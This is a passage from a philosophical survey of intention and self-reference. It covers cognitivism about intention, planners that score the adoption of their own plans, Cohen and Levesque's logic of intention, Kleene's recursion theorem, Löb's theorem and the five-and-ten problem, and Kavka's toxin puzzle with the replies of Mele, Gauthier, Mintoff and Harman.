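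If a coach whom Nora trusts tells her that she will jump, his testimony could move her to the higher fixed point before she has decided whether to jump. She would then have a confident, correct belief that helped to make itself true, but she would still have to decide. Marušić and Schwenkler can say that her belief is not yet an intention because it rests on testimony, but they would have to give up the claim that such evidence is always inconclusive. They would also have to say that when she decides, she either acquires a second belief with the same content or changes the basis of the belief she has. Someone who thinks that intentions are not beliefs can simply say that when she decides, she comes to intend to jump.

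### Intending without believing

Bratman's main examples against cognitivism involve forgetful people. Someone may intend to stop at the bookstore on her way home, or to mail her bills on the way to work, without believing that she will, because she knows she often forgets. In Davidson's example, the action is already under way: a man pressing hard as he writes may be intentionally making ten carbon copies without knowing whether the tenth is coming out.

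Some cognitivists reply that these people intend only to try. But a forgetful person may doubt even that she will try to post her bills. Marušić and Schwenkler instead say, as Harman did about Albert, that many intentions have unstated conditions. This reply is less convincing for Tom, as it was for the sniper. If Tom intended to post the letter only if he remembered, he would have no reason to put it on his shoes. He seems to intend to post it without a stable expectation that he will.

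Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, quotes a weaker condition from Setiya. A person acting intentionally need not believe that he is doing the thing, as long as he is more confident that he is doing it than he would have been otherwise. He can also meet the condition indirectly, if he does the thing by doing other things that meet it. Davidson's man, for example, makes the copies by writing, and he knows that he is writing. Setiya similarly claims that forming an intention raises one's confidence that one will act. Tom may satisfy this too, if deciding to post the letter raises his confidence that he will post it from zero to 0.4. But raised confidence falls well short of belief, and Sinhababu thinks a theory that treats intentions as desires paired with beliefs about means can explain the same facts.

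In *Why Cognitivism?*, Levy questions the evidence for the view. Cognitivists point out that people express intentions and beliefs in the same words, such as "I am going to fail this exam". Levy replies that people use such sentences for other attitudes too. A five-year-old may say that she is going to be prime minister, and an unprepared student may say "I'm going to pass" to reassure himself, though we wouldn't conclude that he believes it. Even if statements of intention are assertions, they may only suggest, through the ordinary conventions of conversation, that the speaker expects to succeed. Levy concludes that nobody has given a good reason to accept cognitivism, not that it is false.

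Marušić and Schwenkler have two further arguments. If you ask someone whether she will speak at a conference in February, she considers the merits of going, not the evidence about what she tends to do, and her answer expresses both her intention and her belief. She also books a hotel, which makes sense only if she believes that she will be there. Grice's account can explain the booking too, because she could infer from her decision that she will be there. How she answers the question is harder for his account to explain, because she doesn't seem to make any such inference.

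### What the self-reference contributes

Setiya's self-referential version of cognitivism explains better than simpler versions why we should intend the means to our ends. If Peter intends to clean the oven and thinks he must buy oven cleaner first, he ought to intend to buy it. Cognitivists want to derive this from the requirement that beliefs be coherent. Bratman objects that coherence requires only that Peter *believe* he will buy the cleaner, which he could do without intending to buy it. Setiya therefore limits the requirement to means that Peter thinks he must now intend to achieve his end. Peter must then believe that his present intention will lead him to buy the cleaner. If intentions are beliefs about their own effects, having this belief is already intending to buy the cleaner. Otherwise, Peter could satisfy the requirement by wrongly believing that he has the intention.

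Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, thinks that people do make this kind of mistake. Following Frankfurt, he describes someone who believes he has made up his mind, but discovers when the time comes that he was never really moved to act. If that is possible, believing that one will do something, even for practical reasons, is not enough for intending to do it. Clark also objects that nobody calls an intention false when the person fails to act. Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, is unpersuaded by this objection, because we do say that the person was mistaken in thinking he would act. He treats Frankfurt's case as more serious. He now argues that in the central case, a person's practical belief that she is going to do something makes it true that she is going to do it. He means "going to" in the sense in which someone can have been going to buy a Ford and then not bought one.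 Frankfurt's undecided man presumably falls outside the central case, but Schwenkler still has to account for his belief.

Clark's own view is a weak cognitivism. He holds that an intention requires a belief, as a planet requires a star, but that the intention neither is the belief nor contains it. Peter might still believe that his intention will lead him to clean the stove. But then his belief refers to his intention, and neither has to refer to itself.

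If even weak cognitivism is false, the self-referential beliefs that Velleman and Setiya describe may exist in some people, but intending can't consist in having them. Harman's longer argument loses its first premise, though his conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Searle's claim still stands because it never relied on that premise, and Pacherie's explanation of self-reference still stands too. The satisfaction claim, that an intention succeeds only if it causes the action, doesn't depend on cognitivism either.

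Cognitivism also doesn't require self-reference. On Marušić and Schwenkler's account, Peter's intention can be the belief that he will clean his stove today, held because he thinks it worth doing. If he forgets his intention and then cleans the stove absent-mindedly while on the phone, that belief is still true, but a self-referential belief that he would clean it because of this very belief would have been false.

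## How does a planner account for the effects of adopting its own plan?

Peter's decision to clean his stove had effects before he started cleaning, and there was some chance that he would lose interest by four o'clock. A planner can consider the effects of adopting a plan and the chance of abandoning it when it compares plans, or it can include a reference to adoption in the plan itself. Harman and Searle describe agents whose plans refer to their own adoption or effects, but a planner can predict the effects of adopting a plan without having such plans.

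### Running home or walking home

Suppose a planner, which could be a person or a program, has to get home from work. Running home is worth 10 to it and walking home is worth 8. If it gives up on the way, it has to pay for a taxi, an outcome worth −5. Based on its record, it has a 0.8 chance of carrying out a plan to run and a 0.95 chance of carrying out a plan to walk.

An *execution planner* assumes that it will carry out whatever it adopts:

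1. It lists the candidate plans.
2. For each plan, it works out what will happen if every step takes place.
3. It adopts the plan with the best result.

It compares 10 with 8 and adopts the plan to run.

An *adoption planner* scores the event of adopting each plan, and it counts its own later conduct among the effects:

1. It lists the candidate plans.
2. For each plan, it works out what might happen if it adopted that plan, including that it might give up.
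3. It multiplies the value of each outcome by its chance and adds up the results.
4. It adopts the plan with the highest total.

For the two plans, the totals are:

- Running: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7
- Walking: 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 5 = 7.35

The adoption planner therefore walks. The execution planner expects 10 from running but gets only 7 on average, because it gives up just as often.

The two planners disagree because failure means paying for an expensive taxi. If the taxi were free, running would score 8 and walking 7.6, so both planners would run. The adoption planner prefers walking only if the taxi costs more than about 2.67.

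Adopting a plan can also affect other people. Suppose a colleague will drive the planner's heavy bag home if she sees that it has decided to run, and that this is worth 1 whether or not it finishes the run. The adoption planner adds 1 to the score for running, which now beats walking by 8 to 7.35. The execution planner doesn't count this benefit, because no step of the run causes the colleague to take the bag.

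A *self-mentioning planner* includes a line such as "this plan has been adopted" among the steps or conditions of its plan. As a condition, the line can stop a program that compares several plans from carrying out one it is only considering, though a separate list of adopted plans can do the same. The adoption planner already considers only what would happen after adoption, when the condition always holds, so adding the line does not change its scores, and running still scores 7.

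| Planner | What it scores | What it adopts | Where adoption appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution planner | The plan, fully carried out | Running | Nowhere |
| Adoption planner | The event of adopting the plan | Walking | In the predictions it uses to choose |
| Self-mentioning planner | Either of these | Depends on which it scores | In the plan |

### Should a planner predict that it will give up?

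Many formal methods account for chance events but not for the possibility that an agent will fail to follow its own plan. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe agents that form intentions using a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and events. In their example, a politician called Phil can keep his seat in the House of Representatives or stand for the Senate, and he can commission an opinion poll before deciding. The tree assigns probabilities to events outside Phil's control, such as a 0.42 chance that the poll will favour the Senate, but not to his own choices. Phil then intends whichever course of action the tree shows to be best. He might plan to stand for the Senate if the poll is favourable, but the tree doesn't include the possibility that he will get a favourable poll and then lose his nerve.

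Suppose the planner has a 0.2 chance of failing to run home, with 0.05 due to injuries and 0.15 due to giving up on the last hill, while its failures at walking are all due to injuries. A decision tree would treat the hill as a choice where the planner takes the better option, which is to carry on. It would therefore score running at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25 and recommend it over walking, at 7.35. But if the planner keeps giving up as often as before, running will still average only 7, which is worse than walking.

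*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) raises a worry about having the planner use the accurate figure. Someone who declines to do what she ought to do because she predicts she won't go through with it seems to treat her own choices as mere features of her situation. She dissociates herself from her agency and, in a sense, denies responsibility for how she will act. The worry applies to the 0.15 but not to the injuries, for which she is not responsible.

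The adoption planner has an answer, since it need not treat the 0.15 as fixed. Running beats walking as soon as the chance of finishing exceeds about 0.823. If leaving its wallet at work would make it give up slightly less often, the planner can add this step to the plan and then run. It can only discover that the step is worth taking if it has first admitted that it sometimes gives up. (If the chance of finishing also depends on what the planner predicts, as Nora's chance of jumping did, the planner needs a fixed point.)

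### Is adoption part of the plan or of the planner's beliefs?

Harman, Searle and Mele would give different descriptions of people who plan in these ways. Harman would find the execution planner's reasoning incomplete, because the planner expects to run home but has no explanation of why it will. The obvious explanation is that it has adopted a plan to do so. Searle would say that the planner carries out its plan only if its intention causes the running, and that the intention somehow represents this requirement. Mele would say that the content of the intention is to run home, and that being settled on this plan is a further fact about the planner. Mele's description seems the most natural here, because nothing in the planner's reasoning corresponds to what Harman and Searle would add.

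The adoption planner is a better example for Harman, who held that Judy forms her intention to take a taxi as a means of getting herself to take one. It compares acts of adoption by their results, so it does treat adopting a plan as a means. But the plan it adopts is still just to walk home. If we erased all its predictions about adoption as soon as it had adopted this plan, it would still walk home, and the same events would still count as carrying out the plan. This suggests that the predictions explain why it chose the plan and are not part of what it intends. Harman could reply that the planner will need them again if it reconsiders its plan halfway home. It will, but it will also need to know the price of a taxi, and nobody would include that in the content of its intention.

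The self-mentioning planner's plan includes its own adoption, but this still falls short of what Harman and Searle had in mind. Suppose that at noon the planner adopts the plan to run home, then loses it through a memory fault. At six, a dog chases it all the way home. This matches the plan "run home". It also matches "this plan has been adopted, and I run home", because the planner did adopt the plan. To exclude this case, the plan has to require that adopting it *causes* the running. Harman and Searle thought that ordinary intentions contain such a causal requirement, and a program that only checks whether it has adopted a plan does not represent one.

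### A label is enough

The adoption planner predicts its own conduct, so it may seem to need a model of itself. In fact a program can make the choice with a short table and the cost of a taxi:

| Label | Value if carried out | Chance of carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 0.8 |
| W | 8 | 0.95 |

The program calculates a total for each row of the table and sends the label with the higher total to the mechanism that moves its legs. The labels stand for the two plans, and nothing in the table stands for the program, so a coach could use the same table to choose a plan for somebody else. The program's calculation determines what it does only because the output controls its own legs, much as the name "JP-B4" made Anderson and Perlis's robot drive itself to the repair shop.

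A program that learns from experience could also work without the chances. Suppose it has adopted R a hundred times and finished eighty of those runs. The outcomes add up to 80 × 10 − 20 × 5 = 700, an average of 7. If it stores only this average next to the label, it will make the same choices as the adoption planner without representing that it sometimes gives up.

Labels and averages are less useful when a plan is new. To predict whether it would finish a swim across a lake, the planner needs some knowledge of its stamina and habits. That knowledge is a model of the agent that will swim, but the planner could use it without representing that this agent is itself.

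A planner can use a label to make a plan refer to itself. For example, it can store the plan under the name R and include the condition "R has been adopted". This works until someone saves a copy as S, because the copy's condition still refers to R. A token-reflexive phrase such as "the plan that contains this line" avoids the problem.

### What Cohen and Levesque require an agent to believe

Computer scientists have their own definitions of intention. One of the best known comes from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They start with what they call a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that something be true if it has chosen for it to become true later, believes that it is not true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that it never will. They then define intending to do an action as having a persistent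 goal of a special kind. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the formula:

INTEND₁ x a ≡ P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a)

An agent intends to do an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing that the action was about to happen.

The definition requires the agent to believe, while it has the intention, that it has not just done a in this way. Immediately before it acts, it must believe that a is about to happen, but it does not have to believe any earlier that it will do a. A summary of the theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, lists seven properties of intention that they took from Bratman. One is that agents do not believe they will fail to do what they intend, which is close to Mele's condition. Another is that agents believe they will succeed, but only under certain circumstances, so the theory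 does not include Harman's premise that they always believe this.

The definition also doesn't require the agent to have a belief about what its intention will cause. It requires only a belief followed by an action, however the two are connected. It gives the right result for Mabel, who ran Ted over without expecting to. It works less well for the climber if he feels his grip weakening and correctly believes that he is about to let go. If letting go counts as something he does, the nervous accident would satisfy his intention.

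Munindar Singh found another difficulty, which Creel and colleagues report. An agent that has just performed an action cannot intend to repeat it immediately, because to do so, it would have to believe that it had not just performed the action. A lumberjack could not, for example, intend his second stroke. Self-reference would solve this problem. If each intention required an action caused by that same intention, the first stroke would not satisfy the second intention. Pacherie's two intentions to drink from the same glass raised the same issue. Creel and colleagues solve it without self-reference, by adding an expected outcome to each intention. The lumberjack wants a deeper cut from the second stroke than from the first. Someone who rings an alarm twice wants the second ring to warn whoever is within earshot by then.

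Their revision also moves the belief out of the goal. In the original formula, the belief that a is about to happen is part of the agent's goal. In the revised one, the agent has a persistent goal of doing a with a certain outcome, and it separately believes that it is now doing a and will get that outcome. They call this strong intention and compare it to Searle's intention in action. A weak intention, comparable to a prior intention, is the persistent goal without the belief. The version in *BDI Logics*, a survey of logics of belief, desire and intention by Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), also keeps the belief separate from the goal. So these logicians could describe intentions as Mele would recommend, without making the agent's beliefs about its own act part of what it intends.

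A strong intention requires high confidence, because the agent must rule out every future in which it fails. A planner with a 0.8 chance of finishing its run could have only a weak intention to run home.

Even the original formula does not imply that an agent has thoughts about its own beliefs. Creel's thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005), which preceded the joint paper, explains that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for people who design agents, not as a logic for the agents to reason with. A designer can check that a robot acts only after predicting its action, even if the robot has no representation of that rule.

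### Programs that describe themselves

Some designs do give the program representations of its own mental states. In his thesis, Doyle (1980), in *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, treated reasoning as "a species of action", so that a program could decide which inferences to make in the same way as it decides what else to do. His design, SEAN, is a set of logical theories with a language that includes a name for the whole program. SEAN can use this name to ask, for example, whether a possible new belief is consistent with everything it now believes. (Doyle notes that Searle and others deny that a program as such has a psychology, and he leaves that dispute to them.)

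SEAN records each inference, including those by which it forms intentions, and can later find fault with them. Doyle illustrates this with a robot, Robbie, who is opening a door when he sees a woman approaching. Chivalry gives Robbie a reason to hold the door for her. He then reflects that she may find chivalry insulting, which defeats that reason. But ordinary politeness gives him another, and he holds the door.

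Doyle separates an intention's content, which is a concept such as holding the door, from the additional information that makes SEAN treat this concept as an intention. This is close to Mele's distinction between a plan and an attitude towards it. The reasons for an intention belong to the additional information, so SEAN's record of its inferences does not by itself make its intentions self-referential, even though the program has extensive access to its own states and can always look up how it came to adopt an intention.

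Doyle would have objected to the adoption planner's arithmetic, because he thought that intelligent machines should avoid numerical weighting schemes that force all reasons into a single order. If SEAN kept giving up on its runs, it could treat this as a reason that defeats its reason for running. It could also treat running as a skill that falls short of its specification, and deliberate about how to repair that skill.

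A program can also represent a good deal about itself without predicting whether it will stick to a plan. *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2011) describes an agent called ME (Motivated Explorer) that operates in a simulated world of places and roads. ME can represent that it has a certain key, or that it does not know whether a certain fruit is edible. To plan, it searches through possible sequences of actions up to a set length and calculates the expected net reward of each. It then performs the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

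ME scores these sequences using simplified descriptions of its actions. For instance, it assumes that a drink takes one unit of time and removes its thirst completely. The simulation uses separate descriptions of what really happens, in which other events can interrupt an action. ME is therefore an execution planner, although Liu and Schubert call it self-aware. It handles interruptions by replanning after each action, but as they describe the search, it does not check whether it will still prefer the rest of the sequence after taking the first step. ME's performance deteriorated when they removed its ability to plan and reason ahead, which shows the value of looking ahead but not of predicting one's own changes of mind.

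Other practical designs represent even less about themselves. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, which engineers first used to detect faults on the Space Shuttle, uses a fixed process to decide which plan to execute. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, call this "procedural reflection". They point out that the system cannot learn models of itself or reason recursively about its own reasoning. They also report that a survey of belief-desire-intention designs based on the system found only one paper that implemented any reflection.

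### How a program can obtain its own description

A planner with no record of its past behaviour might try to predict what it will do by studying its own program, which requires the program's complete text. The program can contain instructions for producing that text, so it doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, which would also have to include a copy of the copy, and so on.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) shows that this can always be done. Let Q be any computable task that starts from the text of a program and some further input y. According to the theorem, there is a program e that, given y, does exactly what Q would do with e's own text and y. The construction has four steps:

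1. For any program text x, let D(x) be the text of the program "Run x, giving it x as its first input".
2. Write a program d that takes a text x and an input y, writes out D(x), and then performs Q on D(x) and y.
3. Let e be D(d), which is the program "Run d, giving it d as its first input".
4. When e receives y, it runs d on d and y. By step 2, d writes out D(d), which is the text of e, and performs Q on that text and y.

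The text of e includes the text of d but not a copy of e. If Q is the task of printing the text it starts from, then e prints its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine.

The theorem gives a program its own text in the same form as it might receive any other program's text, but no concept of itself or understanding of what the text will do. If a planner tries to find out what it will choose by running a copy of its own program, the copy will begin by running another copy, and none of them will ever reach a decision. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a related limit. An agent that modelled its surroundings in every detail would also need a model of itself that was as big as the whole agent.

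A planner can try to prove things about its own program instead of running it. It can then draw conclusions about a long calculation without doing the calculation, but this approach creates a different problem.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose that a planner reasons in a formal system with fixed axioms and rules, strong enough to describe computer programs and its own proofs. Write □P for "there is a proof of P in this system". One might expect the system to be able to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since this only says that if P has a proof, then P is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway. In symbols:

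□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which we can construct in much the same way as Kleene's program. Assume the system proves □P → P, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P".

1. Suppose that L has a proof. The system can check this proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. L says that if L has a proof, then P. So the system can prove P.
3. By our assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if L has a proof, then P.
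4. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L has a proof, then P". But this sentence is equivalent to L, so it has now proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, the system can prove that it does, and from this and L it proves P.

If we can prove that P is true whenever P is provable, then we can prove P. This is harmless in mathematics, but not in an agent that acts on what it proves about its own actions.

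### Choosing between five dollars and ten

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The rules of the situation are simple: if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 10. The agent knows these rules and its own program. Its program is as follows:

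- Search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
- If the search finds a proof of such a sentence in which x is greater than y, take the five.
- Otherwise, take the ten.

If the agent searches for long enough, it will always take the five, even though taking the five should never turn out to be better. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

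1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent will find it and take the five, since 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so "A = 10" is false. In ordinary logic, an "if" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part says. So the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3.
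5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent has made no logical error and believes nothing false. The sentence "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, but only because the agent does not take the ten. The agent needed to know how much it *would* get if it took the ten, which the proof does not establish. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent's own choice makes the sentence true.

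The example is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the program takes the five when it finds a suitable proof and the ten when it doesn't. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better option. In this simple situation it takes the ten. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the situation becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated situation the agent may find a spurious proof before the right one.

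The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* traces the fault to a rule hidden in the program, which is in effect "if I can prove that I will take the five, I will take it". Proving that it will do something gives an agent no reason to do it. An agent can know in advance what it will choose, as in Hieronymi's example of adopting a child, but it still has to choose based on its reasons. The agent with the two bills goes wrong because it acts on a proof about what it will do instead of comparing the options.

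### Learning about the option not taken

Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. To find the chance of getting home if it runs, a planner might divide the chance that it both runs and gets home by the chance that it runs. If the planner is certain that it will walk, both chances are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the obvious remedy, keeping the planner slightly uncertain about what it will do, often fails. In one of their examples, an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can calculate what to expect if it goes right, but it expects disaster because its circuits would be damaged. If it goes left for this reason, it is choosing badly, because it has learned nothing about the right path itself.

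The adoption planner has no trouble choosing between running and walking, because it never tries to prove which plan it will adopt, and its table records what happened when it adopted each one. But the table can go out of date. Suppose the planner walks home for a year and becomes fitter, so that its chance of finishing a run rises to 0.9. Running would now score 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, but the planner still has the old score of 7 for running, so it keeps walking.

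The planner could correct this by occasionally choosing a plan at random, which is called epsilon-exploration. Demski and Garrabrant say the agent must not be able to predict when it will do so, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and not apply what it learns from them elsewhere. Even then, random trials can mislead. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her program. If she steals once at random, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. If stealing were her settled policy, he would see this in her program and not trust her. Similarly, the planner may be less likely to finish a run it starts at random than one it decided on that morning, because deciding early lets it pack its running shoes and lets its colleague take the bag.

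## Can an agent adopt a plan only because adopting it pays?

The planner whose colleague took its bag benefited just from adopting the plan to run home, but it also had an ordinary reason to run. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a plan whose only benefit comes from adopting it.

A billionaire offers Ruth a million dollars if at midnight tonight she intends to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. A brain scanner that she trusts will detect whether she has the intention at midnight, and by ten in the morning she will know whether the money is in her account. She is then free to change her mind and not drink the toxin.

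Suppose that Ruth would pay $10,000 to avoid the day of illness. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Ruth drinks | Ruth does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| She intends at midnight to drink | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| She does not intend at midnight to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

At midnight, a planner that scores adoption compares the rows. If q is its chance of drinking the toxin after adopting the plan, adopting is worth 1,000,000 − 10,000q dollars. That is at least $990,000, while turning down the offer is worth nothing. By tomorrow afternoon, however, the row is fixed and the planner can choose only between the columns. In either row, not drinking is better by $10,000. Wapner's mathematical model in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* also gives the best course of action, but he considers that action irrational and the model therefore useless to a rational player.

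### Why Ruth cannot simply decide to drink

Ruth would most like to get the million dollars without the illness. But if she plans to intend tonight to drink the toxin and then change her mind in the morning, she does not intend to drink it. Kavka says that at most she intends to intend to drink it.

Her difficulty is as follows:

1. Ruth expects that tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to.
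2. She expects to act on the reasons she will have then.
3. So she is convinced that she will not drink it.
4. Nobody can intend to do something while convinced that he or she will not do it.
5. So Ruth cannot intend at midnight to drink the toxin.

Step 4 is Mele's weak condition on intending. Harman's stronger premise, that Ruth must believe she *will* drink, leads to the same result. The problem is easy to miss in the formula for the value of adoption, because the value is highest when q is zero, when Ruth would be adopting a plan she is sure she won't follow. Confidence can't help her as it helped Nora on the diving board, because Ruth will have the same reasons in the afternoon whatever she predicts at midnight. The only prediction that stays correct is therefore that she won't drink.

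Kavka points out that if intentions were commands to oneself, Ruth would only have to give herself the command at midnight. Similarly, a program could write the label "drink" in its list of adopted plans. But if the program will compare its options again tomorrow and decide not to drink the toxin, the label doesn't affect what it does, and it is doubtful that the program intends to drink.

Ruth could give herself a reason to drink by arranging a penalty for not drinking. She could sign a contract to donate everything she owns to her least favourite political party, or hire a hitman to kill her, if she doesn't drink. Either arrangement would make not drinking (the right-hand column of the table) worse than drinking (the left). But the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

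Self-referential content does not help her either. If Ruth is convinced that she won't drink the toxin, she is also convinced that no intention of hers will lead her to drink it. The prize depends only on whether she has the intention at midnight, not on what the intention later causes or whether its content refers to those effects. Ruth might think "this very intention will make me rich", which would be self-referential and possibly true, but the billionaire is paying for an intention to drink.

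Ruth's case raises a question about Harman's short argument. Judy forms her intention as a means to taking a taxi, and Harman infers that her intention includes intending to have that very intention. Ruth wants an intention as a means to something other than the intended action. She may intend to have that intention and still not have it, so in her case the two must be separate states.

### Ted, who will drink the toxin anyway

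Kavka's own explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons to act, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. Ruth has a strong reason to intend to drink, the million dollars, but no reason to drink, so she gets nothing unless she resorts to a trick. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they want to, just as they cannot believe whatever they want to.

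Mele thinks this explanation is too strong. Suppose Ruth slips the toxin into tomorrow's tea and expects to forget doing it. She can then intend to drink the toxin unwittingly along with her tea, although she has no reason to drink it. Her plan breaks the rule against forgetting, but it shows that an intention does not always need a reason for the intended action.

Mele invents Ted as an example of someone who could win within the rules. Ted is convinced that an evil genius will make him drink any nonfatal toxin nearby, so he rules out the outcomes in the right-hand column of the table. He will lose $10,000 if he doesn't intend to drink and gain $990,000 if he does, so he decides that he might as well intend to. He still has no reason to drink the toxin, because drinking it gets him nothing. He controls only whether he drinks it intentionally, and since he doesn't care about that for its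 own sake, he can choose based on the prize, just as people who are indifferent between two options can choose by tossing a coin.

Ted could still change his mind after the money arrives. Mele therefore adds that Ted never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, and that he has no reason to give this one up because he will be ill either way. So Ted drinks the toxin intentionally and for no reason. Many philosophers of action, including Davidson, had thought it impossible to act intentionally for no reason.

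Kavka's explanation is about all intentions, so a single possible exception is enough to refute it, even one as strange as this. On Mele's account, Ruth's problem is that she is convinced she won't drink, and her lack of reasons matters because it produces that conviction. Mele does not think this loosens the connection between reasons and intentions much for ordinary people. If the connection were loose, he says, someone much less peculiar than Ted could have won the money.

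### Gauthier's case for drinking

Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that Ruth should drink the toxin. He starts with two farmers who would each do better if they harvested together. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week and the second's a week later. The second farmer will help next week only if he expects help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his crops are in, he will gain nothing by helping. If he always does whatever will be best for him from then on, he cannot sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help, so both will harvest alone.

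Gauthier concludes that people should choose among whole courses of action. The first farmer would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he cannot choose that combination, because an assurance he has already chosen to break is not sincere. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. In Ruth's case, the combination that nobody can choose is worth $1,000,000, and the best course she can choose is worth $990,000.

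On Gauthier's account, when the afternoon comes, Ruth should compare the most she can get by acting compatibly with her intention, which is $990,000, with what she would have had if she had never committed herself, which is $0. Because the first amount is at least as great as the second, she should drink. If it were smaller, her commitment would have proved foolish, and she should simply do whatever is best from then on. So if the billionaire went bankrupt overnight and never paid, keeping to her intention would leave her at −$10,000, and she should pour the toxin away. If Ruth reasons this way, she expects to drink if she has the money, so she is no longer convinced that she won't.

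The obvious objection is that by the afternoon Ruth is choosing between $990,000 and $1,000,000, and $0 is no longer an option. Gauthier accepts that his comparison may include an amount she can no longer end up with. He includes it because he thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, and his lets Ruth form an intention worth a million dollars. Opponents can agree that it would pay her to deliberate this way and still say that drinking the toxin is irrational, but then they must also say that it would be rational for her to make herself irrational. Gauthier calls it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin" and thinks we should prefer an account of rationality that doesn't defeat its own purpose.

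Gauthier also imagines Ruth tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that will release the toxin in the morning. She would put up with this for a million dollars if it convinced the billionaire, so surely, he argues, she would do better to make up her mind to drink the toxin and avoid the uncomfortable night. But this shows only that making up her mind would be worthwhile, which his opponents accept. The dispute is about the choice she faces in the morning, which she still has if she has only made up her mind but not if she is tied to the couch.

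Ken Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects the idea that an action inherits its rationality from the intention behind it. He rejects both Gauthier's argument for it and an argument that treats an intention as a promise to oneself. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, also criticises Gauthier's answer and a related one by Edward McClennen. Gauthier's view seems most attractive in the harvest example, though some of its appeal there may come from the thought that not returning the help would be unfair. Gauthier means to set morality aside, and nobody would be wronged if Ruth didn't drink the toxin.

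### Can deciding give Ruth a reason to drink?

People do seem able to win smaller prizes of this sort. Mintoff quotes an example by Howard Sobel in which you get a nickel now for intending to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, and you keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. It seems a rational person could get the nickel, although handing over the pencil brings no benefit and is a slight bother. Mintoff infers that adopting the intention must make it rational to hand over the pencil, because rational people don't intend to do irrational things.

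Kavka can reply that handing over a pencil is hardly any trouble, and he claims only that people cannot intend to do what they have no reason to do *at least* when they have substantial reasons not to do it. The nickel case therefore doesn't show that Ruth could win the million, but Kavka still has to explain how much trouble is too much and why the amount should matter.

Mintoff considers several explanations of how an intention could make an action rational. One of them, from Sobel, is that a person can decide so firmly that she becomes unable to do anything else, as if she had handcuffed herself to a stove to avoid answering the door. This would remove the right-hand column from Ruth's table, as the evil genius removes it from Ted's. Mintoff objects that being unable to do otherwise is not the same as intending. Someone in handcuffs may struggle to get free, and she can't reconsider if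 she realises she has made a mistake. He admits that irrevocable decisions would be useful in the toxin puzzle, but sees no reason to think rational people can make them, just as rational people need not have only true beliefs.

Mintoff rejects this and other explanations and recommends a closer look at the view, which he attributes to Gauthier, that intentions provide reasons of their own. Mintoff (1996) had already extended Bratman's theory of intention to argue that it can be rational to act on a rational intention, including in the toxin puzzle. If that argument applies to Ruth, she drinks and ends up with $990,000. But eliminating the alternatives is convincing only if intentions do make actions rational in such cases, and Kavka denies that they do in the toxin puzzle.

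In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1998), a chapter in a collection edited by Jules Coleman and Christopher Morris, Harman argues that Ruth can have a reason to drink the toxin if she acquires a new desire. Suppose that when she decides to drink it, she comes to want to, and that satisfying this desire would be worth v dollars to her. Drinking after the money arrives is then worth 990,000 + v, and not drinking is worth 1,000,000. If v is more than 10,000, she has sufficient reason to drink, and if she foresees this at midnight, she can intend to drink.

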